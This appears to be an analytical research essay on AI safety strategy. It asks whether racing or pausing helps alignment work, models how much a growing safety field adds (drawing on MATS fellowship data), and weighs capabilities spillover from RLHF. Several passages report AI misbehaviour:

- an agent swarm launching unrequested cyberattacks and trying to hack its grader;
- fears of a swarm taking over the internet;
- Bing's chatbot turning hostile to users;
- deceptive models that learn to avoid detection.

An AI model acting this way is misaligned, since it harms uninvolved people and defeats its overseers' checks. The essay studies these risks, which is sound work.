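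They made a weaker argument that, because progress is exponential, even a small early push can have large consequences later. A commenter pointed out that this is true of the level of capability but not of how much sooner AI reaches it. If capability doubles every year and somebody doubles it overnight, it will be twice as high on every later date as it would have been, but AI will reach any given threshold exactly one year sooner, however distant the threshold is.

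Two extreme cases show when closing an overhang helps. The same commenter imagined a button that instantly does half of all the capabilities research remaining before AGI, then halts such research for as long as that half would have taken. AGI arrives on the original date, but safety researchers have far better systems to work with while they wait, so *f* is 0 in the formula. At the other extreme, closing the overhang is the only step left before AGI, so closing it uses up all the remaining time. Real cases lie between the two, and the type of research matters. Christiano thinks a simple overlooked idea is a poor way to hold AI back, because researchers will find it quickly once it matters. But a new chip factory takes years to build, however much people want it.

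### Would the final period be longer?

If overhangs are common, other technologies should also catch up rapidly after interruptions. For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by a burst of growth back to the old trend, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which made no significant progress between 1939 and 1963. Engines improved in the meantime, and once private buyers could get jet engines, the record rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend. Fibre-optic cables did catch up after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause, as the next generation needed three changes at once.

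AI Impacts suggests several reasons for this. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and students go elsewhere while it lasts. Progress in the technology's inputs may also slow, because the makers of those inputs have lost a customer. Very fast cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, so the lack of demand from them did not slow progress in engines. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for advanced chips.

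This evidence weakens the overhang argument against pausing today more than it weakens Christiano's claim about 2017. AI made up a much smaller share of chip makers' business then, so chips would have kept improving without it, much as jet engines did. Christiano also had in mind slower scaling and overlooked ideas, which would not have driven investors away as a ban would.

Byrnes doubts that anyone can tell which kinds of progress lengthen the final period, because that would require knowing which obstacles to AGI researchers will overcome last. A supporter of the overhang argument had listed better neuroscience among the things that would make later progress too fast. Byrnes replies that if AGI requires better neuroscience, the same argument implies that people should speed it up now, to start the final period sooner. He also thinks the world already has far more computing power than AGI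 requires, in which case larger training runs would not use up the overhang.

He compares hurrying towards the final period to having every alignment researcher hibernate for some years and then return to work. They would have the same final years to work in, but would lose the years they slept through. One reader objected that this misdescribes his opponents, who think hurrying would make the final period longer. The comparison is fair only if hurrying would not lengthen that period. So far it does not seem to have done so, since the growth of METR's time horizon has sped up. The time horizon might have grown even faster if companies had begun to scale up later, so the record doesn't refute Christiano, but it doesn't support him either.

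Even with better systems to study, researchers who start late would have disadvantages. Byrnes expects them to be in a hurry, because somebody less careful will deploy AGI if they don't. A researcher who can reproduce deception in an early AGI may still not know how to remove it, and an apparent fix may only teach the system to avoid getting caught. If the right answer is to abandon the design and start again, nobody will have time. Early findings can still influence which design people pursue.

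### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023?

Amodei combines the access view with a call to slow down. He writes that when people proposed a pause in 2023, nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models at that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so he wants more time with them.

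Amodei's main example of AI going wrong is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. Researchers could hardly have studied this behavior with the models of 2023, which supports the access view. But Amodei also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. A system capable enough to exhibit the most serious failures may be close to causing serious damage, so researchers may not have long to study it safely.

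If Amodei is right about 2023, ChatGPT's release was largely excusable, but he contrasts the two dates somewhat too sharply. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was openly hostile to some users in February 2023, and people argued at the time about whether its training method was to blame. With another year, they could have learned more about such failures, even if they learned nothing about swarms.

Time in 2023 was also useful for work that doesn't depend on models. A theorist on Soares's 25-year path loses as much by missing 2023 as by missing 2026. The same may be true of institutions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name several problems that progress in machine learning will not solve by itself, such as keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, reaching an agreement between the United States and China, and stopping competition from gradually shifting power from people to AI. They accept that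 language models can improve political discussion. But legislation and cultural change take time, and a race makes companies more secretive, so the public is less able to judge what those companies are doing.

However, institutions need a reason to act as well as time, and the release of ChatGPT gave politicians a reason. Suppose a law takes five years from when legislators become interested. If the release made them interested two years earlier and brought dangerous AI one year closer, they gained a year to prepare. But if they would have become interested a few months later anyway, bringing dangerous AI a year closer lost them most of a year. Amodei's comparison of models with bacteria is not evidence for either case.

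He also leaves open whether the pace of AI development in 2023 shortened the period he now wants to lengthen. He is calling for a slowdown partly because AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, as AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If money that investors committed after ChatGPT's release paid for part of that acceleration, the release also shortened the period when he thinks time matters most.

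### Time at each level of capability

Valuing access to strong systems is compatible with wanting to develop them slowly. What matters is how long researchers have at each level of capability and how much they can learn there:

safety work = *t*₁ × *w*₁ + *t*₂ × *w*₂ + …,

where *t* is the number of years AI spends at a level and *w* is the value of a year's research at that level. A race that doubles the speed of development throughout, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, halves every *t*, and so halves the total whatever the values of *w*. Someone who thinks that nearly all useful work happens at the end should object to such a race as much as someone who thinks every year counts equally.

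Changing the speed of capability progress at only some capability levels has a different effect. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a year of alignment research produces 0.1 units of progress with weak systems, 0.5 with middling ones and 1 with strong ones.

| | Years with weak systems | Years with middling systems | Years with strong systems | Total years | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
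| Original schedule | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| Everything twice as fast | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Weak stage twice as fast | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Weak stage twice as fast, strong stage a year longer | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Weak stage twice as fast, strong stage a year shorter | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 3.5 |

Hurrying through the weak stage removes five years but only a tenth of the safety work. One extra year with strong systems more than makes up for that loss, while losing one removes twice as much safety work as losing all five early years. An event in the weak stage, such as ChatGPT's release, can therefore matter more for how it changes the pace of the strong stage than for the years it removes directly.

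A year of research also becomes less valuable the longer researchers stay at one level of AI capability. One of Byrnes's readers thought that if machine learning had made no progress for 50 years from 2007, alignment researchers would eventually have run out of things to do. He believed the field was still very far from that point. Once returns start to fall, a long pause at one level achieves less than the same time spread over several levels.

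It is harder to say who could make AI development start fast and finish slowly. One commenter suggested that frightened governments would do it. In his example, 95% of progress on alignment happens between "almost-AGI" and AGI. If companies can point to plenty of safety work, they reassure governments and this interval lasts two years. If companies obviously lack safeguards, governments step in and stretch it to eight, which gives researchers four times as long for nearly all the work. Relying on this is dangerous because it treats a lack of preparation as an advantage and assumes that frightened governments will slow AI down instead of racing. Byrnes expects delay to become harder near the end, when many powerful actors can see that AGI is within reach.

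Companies can also slow the strong stage themselves. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research is a step in that direction, but the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls it hopelessly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Halving the time spent at each capability level halves the safety work done there only if the amount of safety labour per month stays the same. Capable AI systems change that amount, because they can do research as well as be studied. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems. Google DeepMind also expects future AI to improve human oversight or even replace it. If AI labour doubles both the speed of capabilities research and the amount safety researchers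 get done in a month, they do as much work at each level as before, in half the time.

Safety researchers have to compete for that labour. The company in the earlier example has 1,000 people working on capabilities and 100 on safety, a ratio of 10 to 1. If AI adds labour equal to 5,000 more people and the company gives 5% of it to safety, the ratio worsens to about 16 to 1. Keeping the ratio at 10 to 1 takes 9% of the AI labour if AI is equally useful for both kinds of research, and about 17% if it is only half as useful for safety. The fifth of its computing power that OpenAI promised to the Superalignment team would have been just enough to cover the 17%, if OpenAI had delivered it and the team had used it all to run AI researchers.

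One of Byrnes's readers used similar reasoning to argue that starting automated research early might be safer. Around the beginning of 2023, only OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had the most powerful models. Anthropic focused largely on safety, so if automation began then, perhaps a third of automated research would go to safety. If it began two years later, after five less careful companies had caught up, the share might be an eighth. The estimate of a third is generous, since it counts everything Anthropic did as safety research. The argument is also a poor defence of ChatGPT's release, because the release helped bring in the additional competitors.

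The reader acknowledged that AI might be good at the wrong kind of alignment research. Companies could automate the parts that resemble ordinary machine learning and neglect the central problems, which require new theoretical ideas. The AI systems would also have to be trustworthy enough not to sabotage the work. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous".

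### Which research will AI speed up first?

Whether AI speeds up safety research or capabilities research first could matter a great deal. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast starting in 2030, but safety research only starting in 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make 20 years of progress at the old pace, and safety research would make two. If safety research sped up two years earlier instead, the figures would be reversed.

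Most forecasts treat AI research as a single activity. When METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to speed up AI research threefold by 2029, experts said 20% and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) said 8%. These figures now look low, since METR estimated in October 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were already advancing about twice as fast as before. That estimate does not show whether safety research there also sped up.

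One forecaster has tried to separate the two by scoring ten areas of research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make work easier for AI to speed up. The factors include clear feedback, short tasks and little need for original insight. The weighted averages were higher for capabilities research.

| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks) | 7.35 |
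| AI control | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Generating and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check) | 4.76 | Post-training (further training of a base model) | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

The forecaster spent about a week on this and combined his own ratings with those of three AI models, so the exact scores mean little. The result also depends heavily on the weight given to computing power as a limit on research. Capabilities research scores about 4 points higher for clear feedback, because a team can see at once whether a model has become cheaper or better at a test. Safety research scores about 3.6 points higher for depending more on labour than on computing power. These two factors have equal weight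 and nearly cancel. If the computing power factor had twice the weight, the averages would be 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. Without it, they would be 4.0 for safety and 7.3 for capabilities.

The evidence from Anthropic suggests that the larger gap is closer to the truth for now. If Davidson is right, a shortage of computing power has not yet held back AI labour there, and safety research will benefit from needing less computing power only if that shortage arrives.

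A commenter gave another reason to expect capabilities research to slow down relative to safety. To improve a model that can already do most week-long tasks, developers have to test it on tasks at least that long, so they wait longer to find out whether each change worked. Much safety research can continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. Developers could avoid the wait by finding quick tests that predict performance on long tasks. The shortening of METR's doubling time suggests that slow testing had not yet held them back by November 2026.

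Companies and researchers can change some of the factors that determine the order. Safety researchers can get better feedback by building small models with a known flaw and measuring which methods detect or remove it. Companies can train models specifically for alignment research, or let safety teams use each new model for a month before capabilities teams get it. A month's head start helps little if a safety team has nothing ready for the model to do, so the forecaster recommends that safety researchers write detailed research proposals while they still have only weaker systems.

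## How much does a larger safety field add?

The break-even calculations also assume that the 1,100th person in the field adds as much as the 400th. There are four reasons to doubt this. Newcomers are less experienced and may be less able. They need scarce mentors and managers. The more people work at once, the more they duplicate each other's work. And as the field grows, people may turn to problems where the work is easier to publish or sell. Each of these effects would show up in different data.

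| Why doubling the field may not double its progress | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Newcomers contribute less | The same judges rating successive intakes, or output per person a fixed number of years after joining |
| Mentors and managers are scarce | Funded posts that stay empty, or worse results for newcomers who share a supervisor with many others |
| People duplicate each other's work | Teams publishing the same result within months of each other, or groups of different sizes tackling one problem |
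| Attention moves to easier problems | The share of people working on each problem, year by year, next to an independent ranking of the problems' importance |

### A model of effective labour

A simple model combines quality dilution, the fall in the average contribution per researcher as a field grows, with diminishing returns to more people working at once:

effective safety labour = (*E* + *q* × *N*)^*p*.

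*E* is the number of experienced researchers, *N* is the number of newcomers, and *q* is a newcomer's productivity as a fraction of an experienced researcher's. The power *p* lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the quality-adjusted headcount doubles progress if *p* is 1, but raises it by only 41% if *p* is 0.5.

On the headcounts given earlier, the field grew from 400 people to 1,100 between 2022 and 2025. If the 700 newcomers are as productive as the original 400 and returns don't diminish, effective labour grew 2.75-fold. If newcomers are half as productive, they count as 350 people and the gain is 1.88-fold. If returns also diminish, with a power of 0.5, the gain is 1.37-fold. The parameters in the table are illustrative.

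| Newcomers' productivity | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as experienced researchers | 2.75 | 1.66 | 1.22 |
| Half | 1.88 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| A quarter | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.08 |

Lost time is much harder to make up when *p* is low. If a field of constant size has ten years left and loses one, it must do 11% more safety work in each of the remaining nine to make up the loss. When *p* is 0.5, that takes 23% more people, or 47% more if the newcomers are half as productive. When *p* is 0.2, it takes 69% more people, or 139% more if the newcomers are half as productive.

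The 1.88-fold figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats everyone in the field in 2022 as experienced. If the field had already been growing by 20% a year, and newcomers take three years to become fully productive, then 42% of the 400 were beginners and the field was equivalent to only 316 experienced people. Growth from 316 to 750 is 2.4-fold. A field that grows at a steady rate always has the same share of beginners, so their inexperience lowers its output without slowing its growth. A sudden influx lowers average output per person, but only until the newcomers have learned the work. If the newcomers are less able, average output stays lower even after that.

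### Evidence from other fields

The closest thing to an estimate of *q* is for the American research workforce. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, report that the share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. They infer researchers' ability from their pay. Researchers who leave for other graduate jobs earn less than those who stay, which suggests that marginal researchers are less able than average. Ekerdt and Wu use this pay gap and the spread of earnings to estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

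On that estimate, tripling the research share raised total ability by only about 53%. If the third who would have been researchers anyway were as able as before, the other two thirds averaged about 27% of their ability, close to the bottom row of the table. Ekerdt and Wu also cite Danish evidence that the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after the government expanded PhD places in 2002.

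These figures apply to AI safety only if its most capable potential researchers joined first. That is doubtful, because the field was obscure in 2022 and mostly attracted people who were already worried about AI. Most of the best machine-learning researchers had never considered joining, so growth could raise average technical ability. The early members were unusual in having thought hard about how advanced AI could go wrong, and growth is more likely to make that less common in the field.

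*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is often cited for the view that extra researchers add little. The paper measures research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, calculated as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to a passage the columnist David Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*.

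But this decline has several causes. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first, which also makes progress harder in a small field, though more slowly. Ekerdt and Wu attribute a substantial part of the decline to falling ability among researchers. Neither cause is evidence of how much people get in each other's way when they work at the same time, which is what *p* is meant to capture. Estimates of *p* in the economic growth literature average about 0.2, though they vary widely, tend to be higher when economists count researchers, and show some signs of publication bias.

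Citation records offer another way to estimate how much a larger field adds. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, predicted that publishing very large numbers of papers would entrench the best-known work, because overloaded readers fall back on what they already know and new ideas compete for the same attention. Data on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects fit this prediction. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74.

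Chu and Evans also measured how disruptive each paper was, meaning how often later authors cite it without also citing the older work it built on. As a field grows, the share of its papers that rank among the most disruptive 5% falls steeply, but their figures imply that the number of such papers still rises.

| Papers published in the field each year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
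|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

When a field grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000, it produces about four times as many highly disruptive papers, which corresponds to a power of 0.6. The next tenfold increase gives only 1.7 times as many, a power of 0.2. This is a rough guide, since it counts disruptive papers rather than progress and measures a field's size in papers rather than people. Chu and Evans accept in their supplement that the age of a field may explain part of the pattern, because small, new fields may try many directions before they settle on one and grow. But they found that size had an effect beyond that of time.

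AI safety is near the top row, with 744 papers at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2025, although counting preprints and blog posts would move it down somewhat. The same conferences accepted about 11,500 other papers that year. If the pattern carries over, a given percentage increase in people currently adds more to safety than to capabilities. But capabilities research also depends on computing power and unpublished company work, which citation data don't cover, and safety papers compete for readers with all other machine-learning papers.

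One disadvantage of a small field is that good ideas can take years to be recognized. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, the papers from 1980 that eventually reached the most-cited 0.1% took a median of nine years to get there. If AGI is less than nine years away, safety researchers will need to recognize good ideas faster than that.

### Are newcomers to AI safety weaker?

The most direct evidence comes from MATS, a research fellowship that pairs about 120 newcomers per intake with about 100 mentors. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares the marks out of ten that mentors gave four intakes.

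| Intake | Fellows rated | Average mark | Share with 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Early 2025 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Early 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The marks show no dilution, but they start too late to compare with the time before ChatGPT. They also cover only people who got through increasingly competitive selection. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, says the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

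Tougher selection raises quality less than these percentages suggest, because applications predict performance poorly. MATS (2026) found that they explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' marks, a correlation of about 0.5. If the applicants were as good as before, taking the top 4.3% instead of the top 33% would raise the average fellow by about half a standard deviation. The true gain may be larger, since MATS could measure the correlation only among people it had admitted. A modest fall in the average applicant's quality would cancel out the gain. Kidd also cites rising scores on a coding test, but MATS found that the test predicts who gets in and does not predict how well they do afterwards.

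A commenter on Kidd's post said the median fellow had obviously become worse over the last few intakes. He said half the fellows could not explain at the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk, and he suspected that mentors' marks had held up because more mentors now want only machine-learning skill. Kidd thinks the claim about half the fellows is wrong. He thinks the commenter is seeing a shift from theory to experiments, with fellows spending more time running models and less time reading about strategy.

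MATS could settle much of this. Each mentor's mark for a fellow is an average of scores for four qualities, including knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. Publishing the scores for those two separately, for mentors who took part in several intakes, would show whether fellows had become better engineers who understand the problem less. The result might still be inconclusive, because mentors seem to form one general impression of a fellow and score all four qualities accordingly.

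The conference papers suggest that *q* is well above zero. MATS led 48 of the safety papers, more than any other organisation, while Google DeepMind led 42. Mentors deserve part of the credit, and companies keep some of their work private, but well-supervised beginners do produce research that passes peer review.

Kidd thinks a larger field would achieve more even if its average quality fell. This is always true in the model because a newcomer's contribution cannot be negative, but the commenter thinks that in reality it can be. He says the people whom a programme tries to keep out learn to imitate what selectors look for and press for lower standards, which makes it harder for everyone in the field to tell good work from bad. He compares this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd replies that MATS has raised its bar with every intake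 for four years and that he has felt little such pressure. Growth would do harm on balance only if newcomers reduced what others achieve by more than they contributed themselves, and neither side has measured that reduction.

### Mentors and managers

Supervision is the easiest of these losses to estimate. If each newcomer takes up 15% of an experienced researcher's time, the 700 newcomers use the equivalent of 105 of the 400 experienced people. Counting each newcomer as half as productive as an experienced researcher, the gain then falls from 1.88-fold to 1.61-fold. This gain is still large, and it grows as the newcomers learn to mentor others.

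The shortage may be a hard limit, however. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that a lack of senior people who can supervise is a major bottleneck for technical organisations, even when they have money. Since a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors well, these organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. Kidd's growth rates fit this account. Applications to be mentors rise by 50% a year and applications to be fellows rise faster, but the number of people in research posts rises by only 25%.

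Many people want to mentor. MATS expected to take 80 fellows in early 2025, but 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223. For early 2026, it accepted only 27% of mentor applicants. So growth isn't limited by how many people are willing to supervise someone for a few months. The limit could be the number of mentors MATS considers good enough, its own budget and staff, or the number of senior people who can supervise a junior colleague for years. Money would quickly fix a shortage of programme places, but not of good researchers. Funding an extra intake under the best of the rejected mentors, and comparing its results with those of the main programme, would help show which of these is the limit.

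Managers seem to be scarcer than researchers. Recruiters report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies for people who run programmes and organisations often attract five or fewer. If so, adding a competent manager may help more than adding a researcher, even though each adds one to the headcount.

AI may also reduce what a beginner can add. MATS's interviewees found that senior engineers get more out of AI agents than juniors do, because seniors notice when the code is badly designed. The interviewees expect demand to fall within two to five years for junior people who run other people's experiments, and to rise for people who can choose which experiments are worth running. Equally able newcomers could then add less than they do now, unless they develop that judgement quickly.

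### What the larger field works on

A field can also grow without putting more people on its hardest problems. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a pessimistic essay from December 2024, calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It argues that most safety researchers now work on easy problems and should instead work on those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

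The organisations listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* changed in the way this argument predicts. Their total technical staff grew by more than half between 2022 and 2025. But the number working on agent foundations, the theory that Soares considers most in need of calendar time, fell from 17 to 8, by which time his own institute had given up technical research. Over the same period, three new organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour grew to 100 people, a sixth of the technical total.

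The evidence from conference papers is more mixed. Until 2022 the largest subject was adversarial robustness, or making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and the number of papers on scheming, deception and monitoring grew from almost zero. These subjects are arguably more relevant to the worst dangers than robustness was. But robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, which all help companies sell products, make up a third of safety papers from 2019 to 2026, while agent foundations makes up about 1%.

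A problem can remain unsolved even after many papers have been written about it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), one researcher's assessment, still lists adversarial robustness as unsolved. Its author thinks models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as work on the central problem. In June 2026, two people in AI safety warned in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. They later called their title unnecessarily provocative and added that much of the field's other work pursues the same goal indirectly. A reply, *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, put the number of people doing direct alignment work at "probably a few hundred", because it included research on current systems that should remain useful for stronger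 ones. It agreed that incremental improvements had attracted much more investment than methods that would work at any level of capability.

Anyone who agrees with Soares should therefore count almost none of the field's growth since 2022 as progress on what matters most, but those who expect to align AI in stages can count most of it.

### What only a larger field can do

The model leaves out some advantages of growth. A better-known field attracts stronger candidates as well as weaker ones. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and computer science departments that were once suspicious of the field now have plenty of students who want to work on it. A programme that fills the same number of places from a much larger pool should get better people, even if the average applicant is worse.

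A larger and better-known field can also draw on people no fellowship could train. MATS's interviewees said that turning a safety technique into part of a commercial model takes senior software engineers with years of industry experience, because the technique must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. AI companies mostly fill these posts from their existing staff. Engineers who transfer are new to safety but already skilled, and may be more productive at this work than the field's veterans.

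The safety field's standing with governments is harder to attribute to its size. Kidd points to the defeat of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the United States. Encode AI, an advocacy group with about seven staff, opposed it alongside child-safety campaigners and prominent supporters of Donald Trump. This suggests that a few people with the right allies can achieve a lot in politics. But such allies may be easier to find when the public has heard of the problem, and the release of ChatGPT helped make people aware of it.

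The last advantage is a better chance of a rare large contribution. Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace want thousands of people to work on alignment, because one of them might be a year away from the crucial insight. Suppose each experienced researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an insight each year, and each newcomer has half that chance. Adding 700 newcomers to 400 experienced researchers raises the chance that somebody has the insight in a given year from 33% to 53%, even though the average researcher becomes less likely to have it.

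But others have to notice the insight and act on it, which Chu and Evans found to be less likely in very large fields. People can also make a large contribution by founding an organisation, which is harder to overlook than a paper. About 10% of the 446 people who have been through MATS have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and had 19 staff by 2025. A few founders like these may account for much of what a training programme achieves, and average marks from mentors would hardly reflect their contribution.

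## How much does safety research speed up capabilities?

Some of what safety researchers produce makes AI more capable or easier to sell, so growth in the safety field also brings the threshold closer. Headcounts don't measure this effect, which is called capabilities spillover or a capabilities externality. RLHF is the best-known example. Estimates of the harm from spillover range from about 1% of the value of safety research to more than 100%.

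### How spillover happens

A method that makes AI safer can also make customers more willing to use it. Companies hesitate to release systems that confidently state falsehoods or fail on unfamiliar inputs, so Christiano expects successful research on honesty and robustness to make AI products more valuable. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes how this could backfire if safety is very hard. Companies would deploy more AI because safety work makes it do what people want, but many of the systems they believed to be safe would not be. The danger is smaller if failures worsen gradually, because every piece of safety work then helps a little.

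Engineering work done for safety research can also speed up capabilities. To apply RLHF to language models, Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with them, while colleagues were developing GPT-2. Christiano, who later led the team, thinks the best argument that OpenAI's safety staff did harm is that they helped train language models. He thinks RLHF itself mattered less.

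A better understanding of how models work could help people design better ones. In early 2023 one forum commenter expected interpretability to inspire new architectures and cited a recent paper as a possible first example. Another replied that he could not name a leading model whose accuracy came from interpretability research. Christiano thought safety researchers' clever ideas mostly made no difference to progress, because companies advanced AI by spending more on larger models.

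Finally, safety researchers sometimes move to other work, as when some members of OpenAI's RLHF team began applying the method to products and became a separate team. Christiano treats deliberate capabilities work by people who care about safety, such as training GPT-3, as a different and much larger source of acceleration than spillover from safety research. An estimate that includes such work will be far higher than one that covers only spillover.

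The answer also depends on how capabilities are defined. A reply under *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if the word covers anything that makes AI more useful, alignment research is part of capabilities research. It is a very small part, though, compared with better chips and programming tools.

### The dispute over RLHF

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in early 2023. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge a model's actions by their likely consequences and train the model to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until it could seize control. But the more ambitious methods he had in mind, such as debate, also involve learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought learning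 from such judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in the problems that would arise once it worked.

He therefore wanted to get the basic method working first. Researchers could then study its real failures, find out which ones it could not fix, and gain practice turning theory into working systems. It is also hard to interest people in a flaw that RLHF might not fix before anyone has tried RLHF.

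Critics say that the same work made AI profitable. Christiano answered that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He said it would matter more later, but that somebody else would have developed it by then. He compared avoiding RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn people against taxation.

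He also made what he called wild guesses about his own influence. He estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 probably put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that this work accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

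Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which had just drawn a lot of money into AI. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and said that its supporters had mostly defended the work by denying this. He also noticed that they claimed credit for work that might not otherwise have happened, which is difficult to combine with the defence that somebody else would soon have done it.

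The two claims can both be true if the benefits come at different times. Suppose a safety team develops a method in 2018, it becomes commercially valuable in 2022, and companies would have had their own version ready by then. Safety researchers get to use the method for four extra years, and capabilities progress does not speed up. If companies would not have been ready until 2023, the team's work puts them a year ahead. Christiano believed companies would have had RLHF ready in time, partly because John Schulman, whose team he thought built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have developed RLHF or something as good. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman was also concerned about safety. Habryka also said that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff came from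 OpenAI.

They also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained the model as a conversational assistant and made it easy for anyone to use at a time when the public still underestimated language models. In comparisons he had seen, an RLHF version of GPT-3.5 was only modestly better than one trained on examples. Another commenter suggested that RLHF's advantage is larger in preventing bad answers than in producing good ones. If so, average quality is a poor measure of RLHF's contribution, because companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how badly it might behave.

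Microsoft's hostile Bing chatbot can't settle whether chatbots need RLHF to be good enough to sell, because it is only one case and outsiders had to guess how it was trained. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and Habryka took the chatbot's failure as evidence that the alternatives were not good enough to sell. Others blamed poor training data, because the chatbot repeated itself in a way that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. It could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find.

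Christiano would blame publicity more than research. Long before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant and used it for research without publicizing it.

### Christiano's general estimate

RLHF might be an exception, so Christiano also estimated the spillover from safety research as a whole. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, he expects they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Adding 10% more people to work directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to speed up capabilities.

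To compare this cost with the benefit of the research, he proposed a simple model in a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 essay by Miotti and others at Conjecture:

cost of spillover ÷ value of safety research = *A* × *B* × *C*.

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He uses 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
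- *B* is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, compared with what the same person would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%.
- *C* is the harm from speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit from speeding up safety research by a month. He guesses 10.

For each month of safety progress, safety researchers also produce *A* × *B* months of capabilities progress, and each of those months does *C* times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. If *B* is 0.1 and *C* is 10, the harm equals 1% of the value of the research when *A* is 1%, and 10% when *A* is 10%.

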